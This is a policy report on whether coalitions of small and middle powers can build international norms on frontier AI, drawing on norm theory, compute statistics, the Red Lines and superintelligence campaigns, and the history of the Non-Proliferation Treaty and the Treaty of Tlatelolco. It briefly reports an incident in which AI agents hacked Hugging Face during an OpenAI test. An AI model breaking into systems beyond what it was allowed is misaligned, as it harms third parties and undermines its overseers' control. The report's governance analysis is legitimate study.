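# Can Small and Middle Powers Shape International Norms on Advanced AI?

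## Who the small and middle powers are, and how to tell whether a norm works

International norms on advanced AI are shared standards of proper conduct for the states and companies that build or use the most capable AI systems. For example, a norm might be that developers test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, or that no AI system may order a nuclear launch. Most of the companies that build these systems are in the United States or China, but a cyberattack or engineered disease made possible by AI could affect people anywhere, so governments elsewhere want a say in the rules. A partial precedent is the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which Canada, Norway, Austria and other states, working with campaign groups, concluded without the United States, Russia or China. AI may be a much harder case, because the states that want the rules also depend on the states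 that would have to follow them.

### Great, middle and small powers

A great power is a state with enough military and economic weight to block or ignore most international rules. In advanced AI, only the United States and China qualify. A middle power, such as Canada, Brazil, South Korea or the Netherlands, has real economic, technical or diplomatic weight but cannot match a great power alone. A small power, such as Ireland, Austria, Costa Rica or New Zealand, has little material weight and acts mainly through diplomacy, law and coalitions.

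The middle category is the disputed one. Stewart Patrick's *The Middle Power Moment* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) traces the idea to the sixteenth-century Italian diplomat Giovanni Botero and finds still no agreed definition, threshold or list. Patrick roughly suggests that most members of the G20, the club of large economies, could count, excluding the United States and China. Several of them would object. India regards itself as a great power in waiting, and Brazil prefers "major" or "emerging" power. Britain and France are former great powers that kept their permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and Russia has both a permanent seat and a vast nuclear arsenal.

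Some of the difficulty goes away if we classify countries separately for each subject. Russia is a great power on landmines and nuclear weapons, but not in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Britain has nuclear weapons and a UN Security Council veto, but in AI it belongs in the middle. William Hague (2026), its former foreign secretary, places it there in *The Future of Multilateralism*, alongside Japan and the European Union.

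The EU is also hard to classify, in its case because it is not a state. It can write binding law for a very large market, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) credits access to that market with changing how large American technology companies behave. But its members often disagree. France at first opposed joining Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains, which the EU then joined in June 2026. It seems best to treat the EU as one middle power on matters where its institutions hold the authority, chiefly trade and market rules, and as 27 separate states on everything else.

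### How far two countries dominate frontier AI

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The second figure understates Chinese investment because it omits much of the state's money. Quartz reports an estimate that government funds have channelled $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000. Everyone else operates on a smaller scale. Five American companies will probably spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, according to Brookings. By comparison, the tender that the European Commission opened in July for up to seven large AI computing centres offers at most €10 billion of public money.

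Computing power, or compute, is distributed nearly as unevenly. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, puts 72 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves some 18 percent for the rest of the world. China's share is smaller when measured by ownership instead of location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates it at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. That estimate excludes chips smuggled past American export controls, which may make up a third of all the compute China has. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world total at that date.

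The gap between countries is smaller in models than in money or chips. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. South Korea's science ministry, which Brookings cites, gives 59, 35 and 8, with the countries in the same order. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points on the Stanford survey's measure of performance. Despite the country's efforts, South Korea's models do not match American or Chinese ones.

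The advantage of this concentration is that a rule would cover nearly the whole frontier if a dozen companies obeyed it. The drawback is that two governments can shield all of those companies from such a rule.

### Whether coalitions of these states can matter

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney (2026), made the best-known case for acting together in *Davos 2026*, his address to the World Economic Forum on 20 January. He said that great powers now use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons, so membership of the old rules-based order no longer protects anyone. He argued that a middle power negotiating alone with a hegemon does so from weakness and competes with its peers to be the most accommodating. His remedy is "variable geometry", in which states form different coalitions for different issues, each with enough in common to act. He also used an example from the Czech dissident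 Václav Havel, in which a greengrocer puts a communist slogan in his window without believing it. The system lasts because every shopkeeper does the same, and it starts to weaken when one of them takes the sign down.

Carney gave AI a single sentence in the part of the speech about coalitions. He said Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", the latter being the giant cloud companies. That aim is about supply, and a coalition could fully achieve it without changing how any developer tests or releases a model.

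Patrick, writing the same month, thinks the conditions for middle-power activism are better than at any time since the Cold War, and gives examples. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted a pandemic agreement without the United States. That November President Trump pressed G20 governments not to sign a summit declaration in Johannesburg, but they went ahead anyway. Small powers can take part too. In January 2021 Costa Rica and France, leading a coalition, began campaigning to protect 30 percent of the planet's land and sea, and less than two years later the parties to the UN biodiversity convention adopted that target.

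Patrick also has reservations. He expects both superpowers to resist. Middle powers want different things, and those of the Global South are less inclined than those of the North to regret the loss of the old order. An earlier standing club, the Alliance for Multilateralism that France and Germany launched in 2019, drew some forty countries but failed, partly because American allies feared offending the United States and partly because it looked too European. Money is another weakness. The United States gave nearly $9.9 billion to UN humanitarian work in 2024 and then cut its contribution to $2 billion, and no other donor made up the difference. Patrick's cases suggest that middle powers will defy Washington over a text more readily than they will pay to replace its funding. He lists AI as a possible field for cooperation but calls it tricky, since partners disagree about how to balance safety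 against innovation and the Trump administration presses them to adopt American technology.

Gideon Rachman, a *Financial Times* columnist, made the blunter objection in late November, after the American, Chinese and Russian presidents had met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent on the great powers, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. The Atlantic Council's *Don't fall for the middle-power mirage* had similarly described the kind of cooperation Carney wants as an aspiration that is not yet achievable. The Indian politician Manish Tewari adds in *Middle Powers In The Fourth Industrial Era* (2026) that the liberal order gave middle powers some part in setting norms in exchange for their military and diplomatic support. If he is right, their influence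 depended on an exchange that no longer interests the other side. But the landmine treaty fits his account poorly, because its sponsors finished it without American backing.

The investment and compute figures support Rachman's argument on AI. So does Washington's brief cutoff of foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, which *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) describes. Carney had already conceded much of the point when he said that countries earn the right to take principled stands by making themselves less vulnerable to retaliation. Whether dependent states can achieve anything in the meantime is still disputed, and the answer depends partly on what counts as an achievement.

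### What a norm is and how it spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, a 1998 article by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Either can exist without the other. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although the nuclear powers never accepted a general ban on doing so. Germany, Italy and Japan all signed the 1928 pact renouncing war, but each had invaded another country by the end of 1939.

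Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle of norms in three stages. In the first, emergence, people they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that some accepted practice is wrong. They usually need an organisation to work from, such as a campaign group or a UN body. If they win over enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point and the second stage, the cascade, begins. Governments now adopt the norm largely because others have. They want to look legitimate, to conform and to be well thought of, and they may adopt it with little pressure from their own citizens. In the third stage, internalisation, which many norms never reach, officials and professions follow the norm out of habit and hardly anyone debates it. Women's suffrage is one of their examples. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, and today a government would find it very hard to argue in public for taking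 it away.

The evidence they had suggested that the tipping point rarely came before about a third of states had adopted the norm, which today would mean some 65 members of the UN. They added that some states are "critical", meaning that the norm's practical goal is compromised without them. In the case of landmines, the critical states were those that made or used the weapons. There were many, so the norm could cascade while several stayed out. Frontier AI has two critical states, so a coalition could reach 65 governments and still lack both.

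### How a treaty comes to bind

States that want a norm in writing usually negotiate a treaty, which governments then sign. Signing signals an intention to join, but until a state ratifies, it need only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the formal consent to be bound, and it often requires a domestic vote. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must agree. A state that did not sign can usually join later by accession. When the treaty enters into force, usually after a set number of ratifications, it binds the states that have ratified or acceded, which are called states parties. Drafters can make the requirements for entry into force too hard to meet. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has never entered into force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and several of them have not ratified it.

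The procedure for agreeing on the text matters as much. Under a consensus rule, any participating state can veto a decision by objecting to it. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, including in their long-running talks on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision.

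### Four tests of whether a norm works

Counting signatures is the easiest way to judge whether a norm works, and probably the worst. Four tests used together are a better guide. Their accompanying examples are invented.

A norm's membership should be judged by how much of the relevant conduct its members account for. If ninety states without nuclear weapons ratified a treaty against letting AI launch them, the treaty would cover no warheads. If every country except the United States and China joined a treaty on training frontier models, it would cover less than a fifth of the world's recent AI compute, according to Epoch AI's figures.

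One test of whether a norm works is whether it changed members' conduct. Compliance alone doesn't show this, because states tend to join treaties that require little of them. For example, two countries might join an agreement requiring outside safety tests before any model goes on sale. One has had such a law for years, while in the other, the leading developer delays a launch by four months to have the tests done. Both countries comply, but only the second provides evidence that the agreement had an effect.

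For AI, the most important test is whether non-members changed their behaviour, because the states outside will probably include the ones that matter. Hague even argues that, for technologies with military uses, an agreement without tough verification (checks that the parties keep their word) does harm, since it constrains honest states and leaves their adversaries free. A norm can still reach outsiders through their need for customers or through stigma, the reputational cost of doing what others condemn. For example, thirty countries might require AI companies to report serious accidents within three days, and an American company with no such duty at home might start reporting on that schedule everywhere because running two systems is a nuisance. The norm would then have influenced a company outside the member countries. But if the company's insurer had demanded the same thing a year earlier,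 the norm would deserve little of the credit.

One way to tell whether a norm works is to see whether it survives serious strain. Until someone has a strong reason to break a norm, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is robust or empty. Suppose a treaty commits thirty members to a common AI safety rule, and a great power threatens to withhold its AI models from any member that enforces it. If five members suspend enforcement but resume within a year, while the rest hold firm, the rule has survived. If all thirty announce a review and let the matter drop, the rule has failed, even if the treaty still requires enforcement. A single violation does not settle whether a norm works. The International Court of Justice reasoned in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that a state which breaks a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception tends to confirm the rule. It is a worse sign when the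 violator sees no need for an excuse and its neighbours do not ask for one.

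## Choosing which AI norm to seek

A coalition must first decide what to ask for. Its demand determines who has to change, how much they have to give up and how others could detect a breach. For example, a group of small states could ask AI companies to report accidents, or it could ask that nobody build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. Reporting accidents would mean some paperwork and embarrassment for a developer, while a ban on superintelligence would end the main project of several of the world's richest companies.

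### The candidates

Many campaigners want "red lines", which the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. Bans on uses cover what people do with AI, such as generating sexual images of children, while bans on behaviours cover what the system itself does, such as copying itself to other computers without permission. Governments can punish people for a forbidden use afterwards, but they cannot prosecute a model, so a ban on a behaviour has to constrain the developer beforehand.

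The demand for human control over force is older and mainly applies to armies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that only humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also asked states to start negotiating a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The United States and China already accepted the nuclear principle in 2024, so a wider agreement on it would change their conduct little and would mainly affect nuclear states that have made no such promise.

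Governments have been most willing to sign demands for testing before release and disclosure of incidents. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), led by Norway and Finland, representatives of 20 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. Neither the United States nor China signed.

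Seven weeks later, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut a model down, even during training. The text is weaker on incidents, where the signatories only saw value in classifying and sharing them consistently and in exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (Xinhua, 2026) reports from a summit in Barbados that Guterres wants countries to share near misses as well.

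A more ambitious demand is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its successor, and the successor then does that research faster. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, wants limits now. Brakel (2026) called for them in *We must pressure AI companies*, a reply to the Norwegian and Finnish initiative, and Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wants every country to halt such work and to exclude companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements.

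The broadest demand is to stop the development of superintelligence altogether.

### The Red Lines call and the Superintelligence statement

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, two non-profits, launched the Red Lines call at the UN in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations now support it, including 15 winners of the Nobel or Turing prizes and 11 former heads of state and ministers. OpenAI's chief scientist and the Chinese developer Z.ai also signed.

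The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Governments will almost certainly miss that deadline. On 23 November Guterres asked states to develop a general framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", so even that would not be due until late 2027 (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The Call's organisers had also described a more modest result for 2026, either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a group of ministers launching them. With less than four weeks left, that looks unlikely too. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

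The September appeal and the Paris Declaration come closest to an agreement, but neither prohibits anything. CeSIA complained that the Paris text lacks effective means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

The campaign has had more success in spreading the idea. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines in September 2026, as Stanciuc reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Participants in the organisers' six workshops, held in five countries, repeatedly named the same six dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This is some evidence of agreement about topics but not about wording, and people who attend red-lines workshops are not a random sample of diplomats. The campaign deliberately endorses no specific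 red line, which probably made it easier to sign but left governments with nothing to adopt. A year after the launch, its organisers took a more specific position by joining AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges limits on recursive self-improvement.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025, makes a single demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. More than 700 people had signed at the launch, including Prince Harry, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). Signatures soon passed 50,000, and AI Safety Newsletter called the signatories the broadest group ever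 to sign an open letter on AI safety.

The statement has no deadline and doesn't specify who would decide that a scientific consensus exists. It also doesn't specify when a developer would have to stop, though campaigners have since drafted a full agreement. If the danger lies in building superintelligence, a ban on only the finished system would come too late. A treaty would therefore have to prohibit some earlier step, and supporters of a ban may disagree about which one.

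### How AI compares with mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Coalitions without the great powers have negotiated treaties banning anti-personnel mines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017). Cluster munitions are bombs or shells that scatter many smaller explosives over an area. The table compares these weapons with frontier AI on six features that affect whether a ban can work. The ratings are rough judgements.

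| Feature | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Modest | Moderate | Very high | High and rising |
| Commercial value | Almost none | Small | None for the weapon, large for reactors | Enormous |
| Actors able to break the rule | Dozens of states, many armed groups | A few dozen states | Nine armed states, some others with effort | About a dozen companies now, more later |
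| Visibility of harm | High | High | Extreme, but no use in war since 1945 | Patchy, with the worst harms still hypothetical |
| Ease of definition | Easy | Fairly easy | Easy | Hard |
| Ease of checking | Use is easy to see, stockpiles are not | Use is easy to see, stockpiles are not | Hard, but inspectors have methods | Large data centres are visible, their work is not |

Armies could give up landmines without much loss. Fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, publicly urged President Clinton in 1996 to accept a ban. A similar letter about AI is hard to imagine, because armed forces already use it to gather intelligence and select targets. In this respect AI is closer to nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning them.

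AI differs from all of the weapons in its commercial value. Mines were cheap and earned their makers little, so few businesses fought the ban. The American companies now investing heavily in AI would lobby hard against any rule that threatened their returns. Nuclear technology offers a partial model, because the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty promised that states giving up the bomb would have access to civilian reactors. A coalition could seek a similar exchange for AI. For example, participants at the Barbados summit wanted shared regional pools of AI chips, which might attract governments that care more about access than safety.

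AI's main advantage over landmines as the subject of a norm is that very few organisations can train a frontier model, while almost any armed group can improvise a mine. This advantage will probably shrink as training gets cheaper. It also depends on what the norm demands, since anyone with a laptop might break a rule against using AI for fraud.

Campaigners against landmines could show photographs of people who had lost legs. AI's harms are harder to see, and some of them happen inside companies. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running. The hack alarmed governments, but there were no injured people to photograph. Small and middle powers therefore have good reason to ask for incident disclosure early, because every other demand needs evidence of harm and disclosure would supply some.

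The mine ban covers devices that explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact, and an engineer can usually tell whether a device qualifies. Cluster munitions took more argument to define, and the 2008 treaty exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if they meet several technical conditions. With AI, the same model may help one person design a vaccine and another design a pathogen. Drafters can set limits on computation as a proxy for danger, but these limits soon become outdated as developers learn to achieve more with less computation.

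Compliance is also hard to check. Mines and cluster bombs leave fragments where they are used, and nuclear inspectors can measure enriched uranium. A large AI data centre is hard to hide, but nobody can tell from outside whether its chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

A coalition can partly control these features through its choice of norm. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would threaten no company's revenue and would apply mainly to the nine nuclear-armed states, but foreign inspectors are unlikely to examine the software in a command bunker. Requiring tests before release looks better, because product launches are public and testing costs little compared with building the model. But it would miss models that companies use only internally, where AI self-improvement would probably happen.

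### What scholars of arms control think

Scholars disagree about how much of this experience carries over to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) argues that past agreements depended on whether states wanted restraint and whether it was feasible. States' desire for restraint depends on how they weigh a weapon's horror against its usefulness, and feasibility depends on a clear rule, a way to check compliance and a manageable number of participants. Scharre and Lamberth doubt that a ban on all military AI could work, but think narrower rules might.

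Matthijs Maas (2019) is somewhat more hopeful in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* He draws on nuclear history to argue that norms can slow the spread of even a strategically valuable technology, and that small communities of experts can help bring about agreements. But he also warns that complex systems have accidents that a human supervisor cannot reliably prevent. If he is right, a promise of "human control" may offer less protection than it appears to.

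The most serious doubts concern inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extend the argument to civilian technology in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They find arms control least promising where military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely used in both the armed forces and the economy. AI seems to meet both conditions.

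In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker suggests that preparation could reduce the difficulties of verifying AI treaties to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. Researchers would need ways to check AI chips without exposing what runs on them, and governments would need to set up a partial inspection system that they could expand quickly. This seems plausible for large training runs, which need thousands of chips in known places, but it would help much less with military software, which an army can alter after the inspector leaves.

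### One demand in two wordings

One of the Red Lines organisers' examples is a ban on developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Suppose a country joins a treaty with that wording, and its leading company uses AI agents for most of its research. The government could let the company's director sign a single page each January authorising all of the year's automated work. It could accept twelve monthly improvements of 6 percent, none of them "significant" alone, although together they would double the model's score. Or it could argue that a model which trains its successor is not improving itself, because the successor is a different model. None of this would clearly break the rule. (In fairness, the organisers offer the wording as an illustration and leave the definitions to later talks.)

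Now suppose the treaty has this invented wording instead:

> No party shall allow an AI system on its territory to start a training run of more than 10^25 operations, or to alter one in progress, unless a named person has approved that specific run or alteration within the previous seven days. Operators shall keep a record of each approval for five years and show it to inspectors within 72 hours of a request.

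The January signature would now be a breach, and the other two excuses would be irrelevant. But the government would still have options. It could allow unapproved runs of 9 × 10^24 operations. It could let AI agents improve the software around a finished model, which may not require a large training run. Or the named person could approve forty runs in an afternoon without reading the details.

The precise version is still better, because its gaps are easy to identify and the parties can close them, for instance by lowering the threshold every year. If an inspector finds an unapproved run above the threshold, the violation is also clear. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of talks between Chinese and Western scientists, would go further and require developers to demonstrate that they will not cross a red line. However, fewer governments will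 sign a precise rule, because they can see exactly what they would have to give up.

### Whether agreement needs a crisis

Some analysts think no demand will produce quick agreement in normal times. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that the United States has no incentive to restrict its companies by treaty when it could do so at home, that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that middle powers mostly want access to the technology. A crisis might change these calculations by making inaction too damaging and weakening vetoes. After the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, for example, states agreed on binding safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked.

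Wilkinson and colleagues do not think a crisis is enough. COVID-19 killed tens of millions of people, but it produced few lasting arrangements for handling similar threats, because governments blamed one another and the World Health Organization was weak. They expect the best results when the harm is undeniable and affects all the major powers equally, and when trusted experts and working institutions already exist. An AI crisis could easily fail to meet these conditions. For example, if an American model crippled Chinese banks, China might suspect an attack even if the United States considered it an accident.

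States do not always need a crisis to agree on a norm. They agreed in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons before armies had deployed them widely, and the mine ban followed decades of injuries rather than a single shock. But armies could do without both weapons, so these cases are weak evidence that states would give up something as valuable as AI.

The main reply to the crisis argument is that a shock only helps people who already have a draft agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues make this point themselves. An American-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, was fully drafted years before governments were ready to adopt the Kigali Amendment in 2016. They recommend similar "off-the-shelf" treaties for AI, with agreed red lines, core obligations that states settle in advance and modules that negotiators can adapt to the emergency. However, they would leave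 the hardest questions about enforcement until later, which makes drafting easier but could leave negotiators arguing about inspections and penalties in the middle of a disaster.

The events of 2026 were a small test of these ideas. Martin describes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* how a series of incidents moved self-improving AI to the centre of public debate, although he thought competition could still make a slowdown unlikely. Within weeks, governments were signing the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, and the Paris Declaration followed in November. Both texts concentrate on testing and incident reporting, and the Paris signatories explicitly built on earlier commitments from Seoul and the G7. Neither limits self-improvement, for which governments had no agreed draft. We would expect this result if a crisis mostly speeds up measures already under discussion,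 but also if governments had picked the easiest demands.

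## Persuading the great powers to adopt a small state's proposal

A small state can sometimes get a rule adopted by proposing something that the great powers have their own reasons to want. Ireland did this with nuclear non-proliferation. In 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed that countries with nuclear weapons promise not to give them to others, and that countries without them promise not to acquire them. Ten years later those two promises became the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty has 191 parties, more than any other arms control agreement, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

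### Ireland's campaign, 1958 to 1961

Only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons when Aiken addressed the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 17 October 1958. Aiken (1958), *Press Release containing a Speech by Minister of External Affairs Frank Aiken*, gives the full text. Aiken argued that the danger rises much faster than the number of countries with the bomb. The three nuclear powers had great cities to lose, but as bombs became simpler and cheaper, small states with less to lose would acquire them, and eventually so would revolutionary groups. He warned that one crude bomb used in a local quarrel could then start a world war.

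He also expected some governments to object to a rule that divided countries into nuclear "haves" and "have nots", but he thought a state lost no sovereignty by voluntarily giving up a right. He admitted that nobody could reliably detect the secret delivery of a warhead to an ally, but he argued that a great power would have little reason to cheat, because giving away a bomb would also mean giving away some of its own influence.

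The Eisenhower administration was unconvinced, because it wanted to share nuclear weapons more closely with its NATO allies, whose faith in American protection had weakened after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The State Department called the Irish resolution "potentially dangerous" and listed six reasons to oppose it, according to the Irish Independent's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. Aiken withdrew his draft and asked for a vote on a single paragraph, which recognised that more nuclear states would make peace and disarmament harder. It passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions. The Soviet bloc voted for it and Western-aligned states abstained, as the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*.

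Aiken returned every year, and the Assembly passed Irish resolutions in 1959 and 1960. In a State Department cable of November 1960, American officials complained that Britain and other allies did not appreciate how the latest resolution might restrict NATO's plans. Opposition politicians in Ireland also criticized Aiken, saying that "a tiny country" should leave such matters to the great powers. The American position changed only after John F. Kennedy became president in 1961. By that October American diplomats were asking their allies to accept the Irish text, but Belgium firmly refused, according to a cable to the State Department (1961).

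The Irish delegate Seán Ronan described the last stage to his superiors in Dublin in *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Ronan, 1961). He reported that Ireland had shown its draft to governments in both blocs before the session. To suit the Soviet Union, the Irish moved a reference to inspection into the preamble, which creates no duties. They also avoided the question of American weapons stationed in allied countries. A rival Swedish resolution raised that question and won 57 votes in committee, but the United States, Britain and France were among the twelve countries that opposed it.

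France could not vote for the Irish text either, but its delegates reluctantly agreed to stay silent if the committee adopted it by acclamation, without a vote. A Peruvian delegate then proposed this. On 4 December 1961 the General Assembly also adopted the text by acclamation, as Resolution 1665. The resolution called on all states, and especially the nuclear powers, to conclude an agreement containing Aiken's two promises. The unanimity was partly procedural, but it gave later negotiators a text that no government had formally opposed.

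### What the smaller states added to the treaty

The main obstacle for the next five years was the Multilateral Force, an American plan for a nuclear fleet that NATO countries would operate together. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty to rule it out, chiefly because it feared the fleet would give West Germany a share in nuclear weapons. The talks took place in Geneva in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, which the two superpowers chaired jointly. The committee had five members from each alliance and eight non-aligned members, including Brazil, India, Mexico and Sweden.

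Washington and Moscow presented rival drafts in 1965. The official history of the American arms control agency, ACDA, dates the breakthrough to private talks between them in the autumn of 1966, when the United States was ready to accept a treaty that prohibited the fleet. By December they had tentatively agreed on Articles I and II, the promises not to transfer nuclear weapons and not to acquire them. They had not consulted America's allies on the wording, and the West German chancellor publicly attacked the American negotiator.

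In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. An American official had warned in April that other countries had a "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status", according to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, a collection of declassified records (Burr, 2018). On 19 September the Mexican delegate, Jorge Castañeda, proposed a separate article on disarmament. It would have obliged the nuclear powers to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" on measures that included a test ban and the elimination of their stockpiles.

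The American delegation objected to "all speed" because other countries might later use the phrase to accuse the nuclear powers of breaking their word. The Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, saw no harm in an article, since "we will be negotiating here for many years". The two delegations kept the article but removed the phrase and the list. In February 1968 Sweden's Alva Myrdal pointed out how much weaker the article had become, and she secured changes that strengthened it slightly. The State Department accepted them mainly to win non-aligned support.

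The result was Article VI, under which every party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline. The table compares the non-nuclear states' main requests with what they received.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Urgent negotiations on a list of disarmament measures | Article VI, without the list |
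| A "duty" to share peaceful nuclear technology | Article IV, a right to peaceful use and a promise to cooperate |
| Access to nuclear explosives for civil engineering | Article V, almost a dead letter |
| Freedom to create regional zones without nuclear weapons | Article VII, much as Mexico proposed |
| Regular conferences to review progress | A conference after five years, with more if a majority wanted them |
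| A promise not to use nuclear weapons against members without them | Nothing in the treaty |
| Inspection of the nuclear powers' civilian plants | No obligation, though the United States and Britain volunteered |

The missing promise on the use of nuclear weapons was a serious loss for countries that were giving up the bomb. In late 1966 the American government privately approved a limited version, over the objections of its military chiefs, but never published it. India also wanted help if a nuclear power attacked it. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told his Soviet counterpart that he did not want a nuclear war with the Soviet Union just to get India's signature. The Soviet Union, meanwhile, refused to admit inspectors to its territory.

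In 1965, the eight non-aligned members asked for "tangible steps" towards disarmament to accompany the treaty or follow it. But Mexico opposed making approval of the treaty depend on such steps, according to Rodriguez's *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968*. Mexico's position probably saved the treaty, because neither superpower was offering any cuts. It also meant that the non-nuclear states would keep their side of the bargain first.

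The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 with 95 votes in favour. It opened for signature on 1 July, and Aiken was the first minister to sign in Moscow. It entered into force on 5 March 1970. India refused to join. France and China, which the treaty recognises as nuclear powers alongside the original three, stayed out until 1992.

### The Latin American treaty

Mexico was also leading a regional effort to keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war in the Caribbean, the Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles led talks in Tlatelolco, a district of Mexico City. The Treaty of Tlatelolco opened for signature on 14 February 1967, more than a year before the NPT. García Robles and Myrdal shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1982.

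The negotiators disagreed about when the treaty should take effect. Mexico wanted it to bind each country as soon as that country accepted it, while Brazil wanted every Latin American state to ratify first. According to a diplomat's report in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the Brazilians stayed "suave and pleasant" and left the arguing to Argentina and Venezuela. The compromise kept strict conditions, including ratification by the whole region, but let any state waive them and be bound immediately.

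This clause allowed the treaty to enter into force on 22 April 1968 for the first states that used it. Brazil ratified that year but did not waive the conditions until 1994, when Argentina also joined. Cuba, the last of the 33 parties, ratified in 2002, so the treaty would have had no legal force for 35 years if Brazil had won the argument.

Nuclear powers that join the second protocol to the Treaty of Tlatelolco promise to respect Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members, a guarantee the NPT lacked. Britain ratified the protocol in 1969, the United States in 1971, France and China in 1974 and the Soviet Union in 1979. The promise required little of them, since none planned to base weapons in the region, and the United States benefited from keeping Soviet missiles out. The American government had also protected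 its main interest beforehand by blocking a Venezuelan attempt to prohibit ships and aircraft from carrying nuclear weapons through the zone.

In June 1968 García Robles advised his government to use the NPT as leverage by not signing it that year unless the Soviet Union signed the protocol. Mexico signed the NPT in July anyway, and the Soviet Union did not sign the protocol for another ten years.

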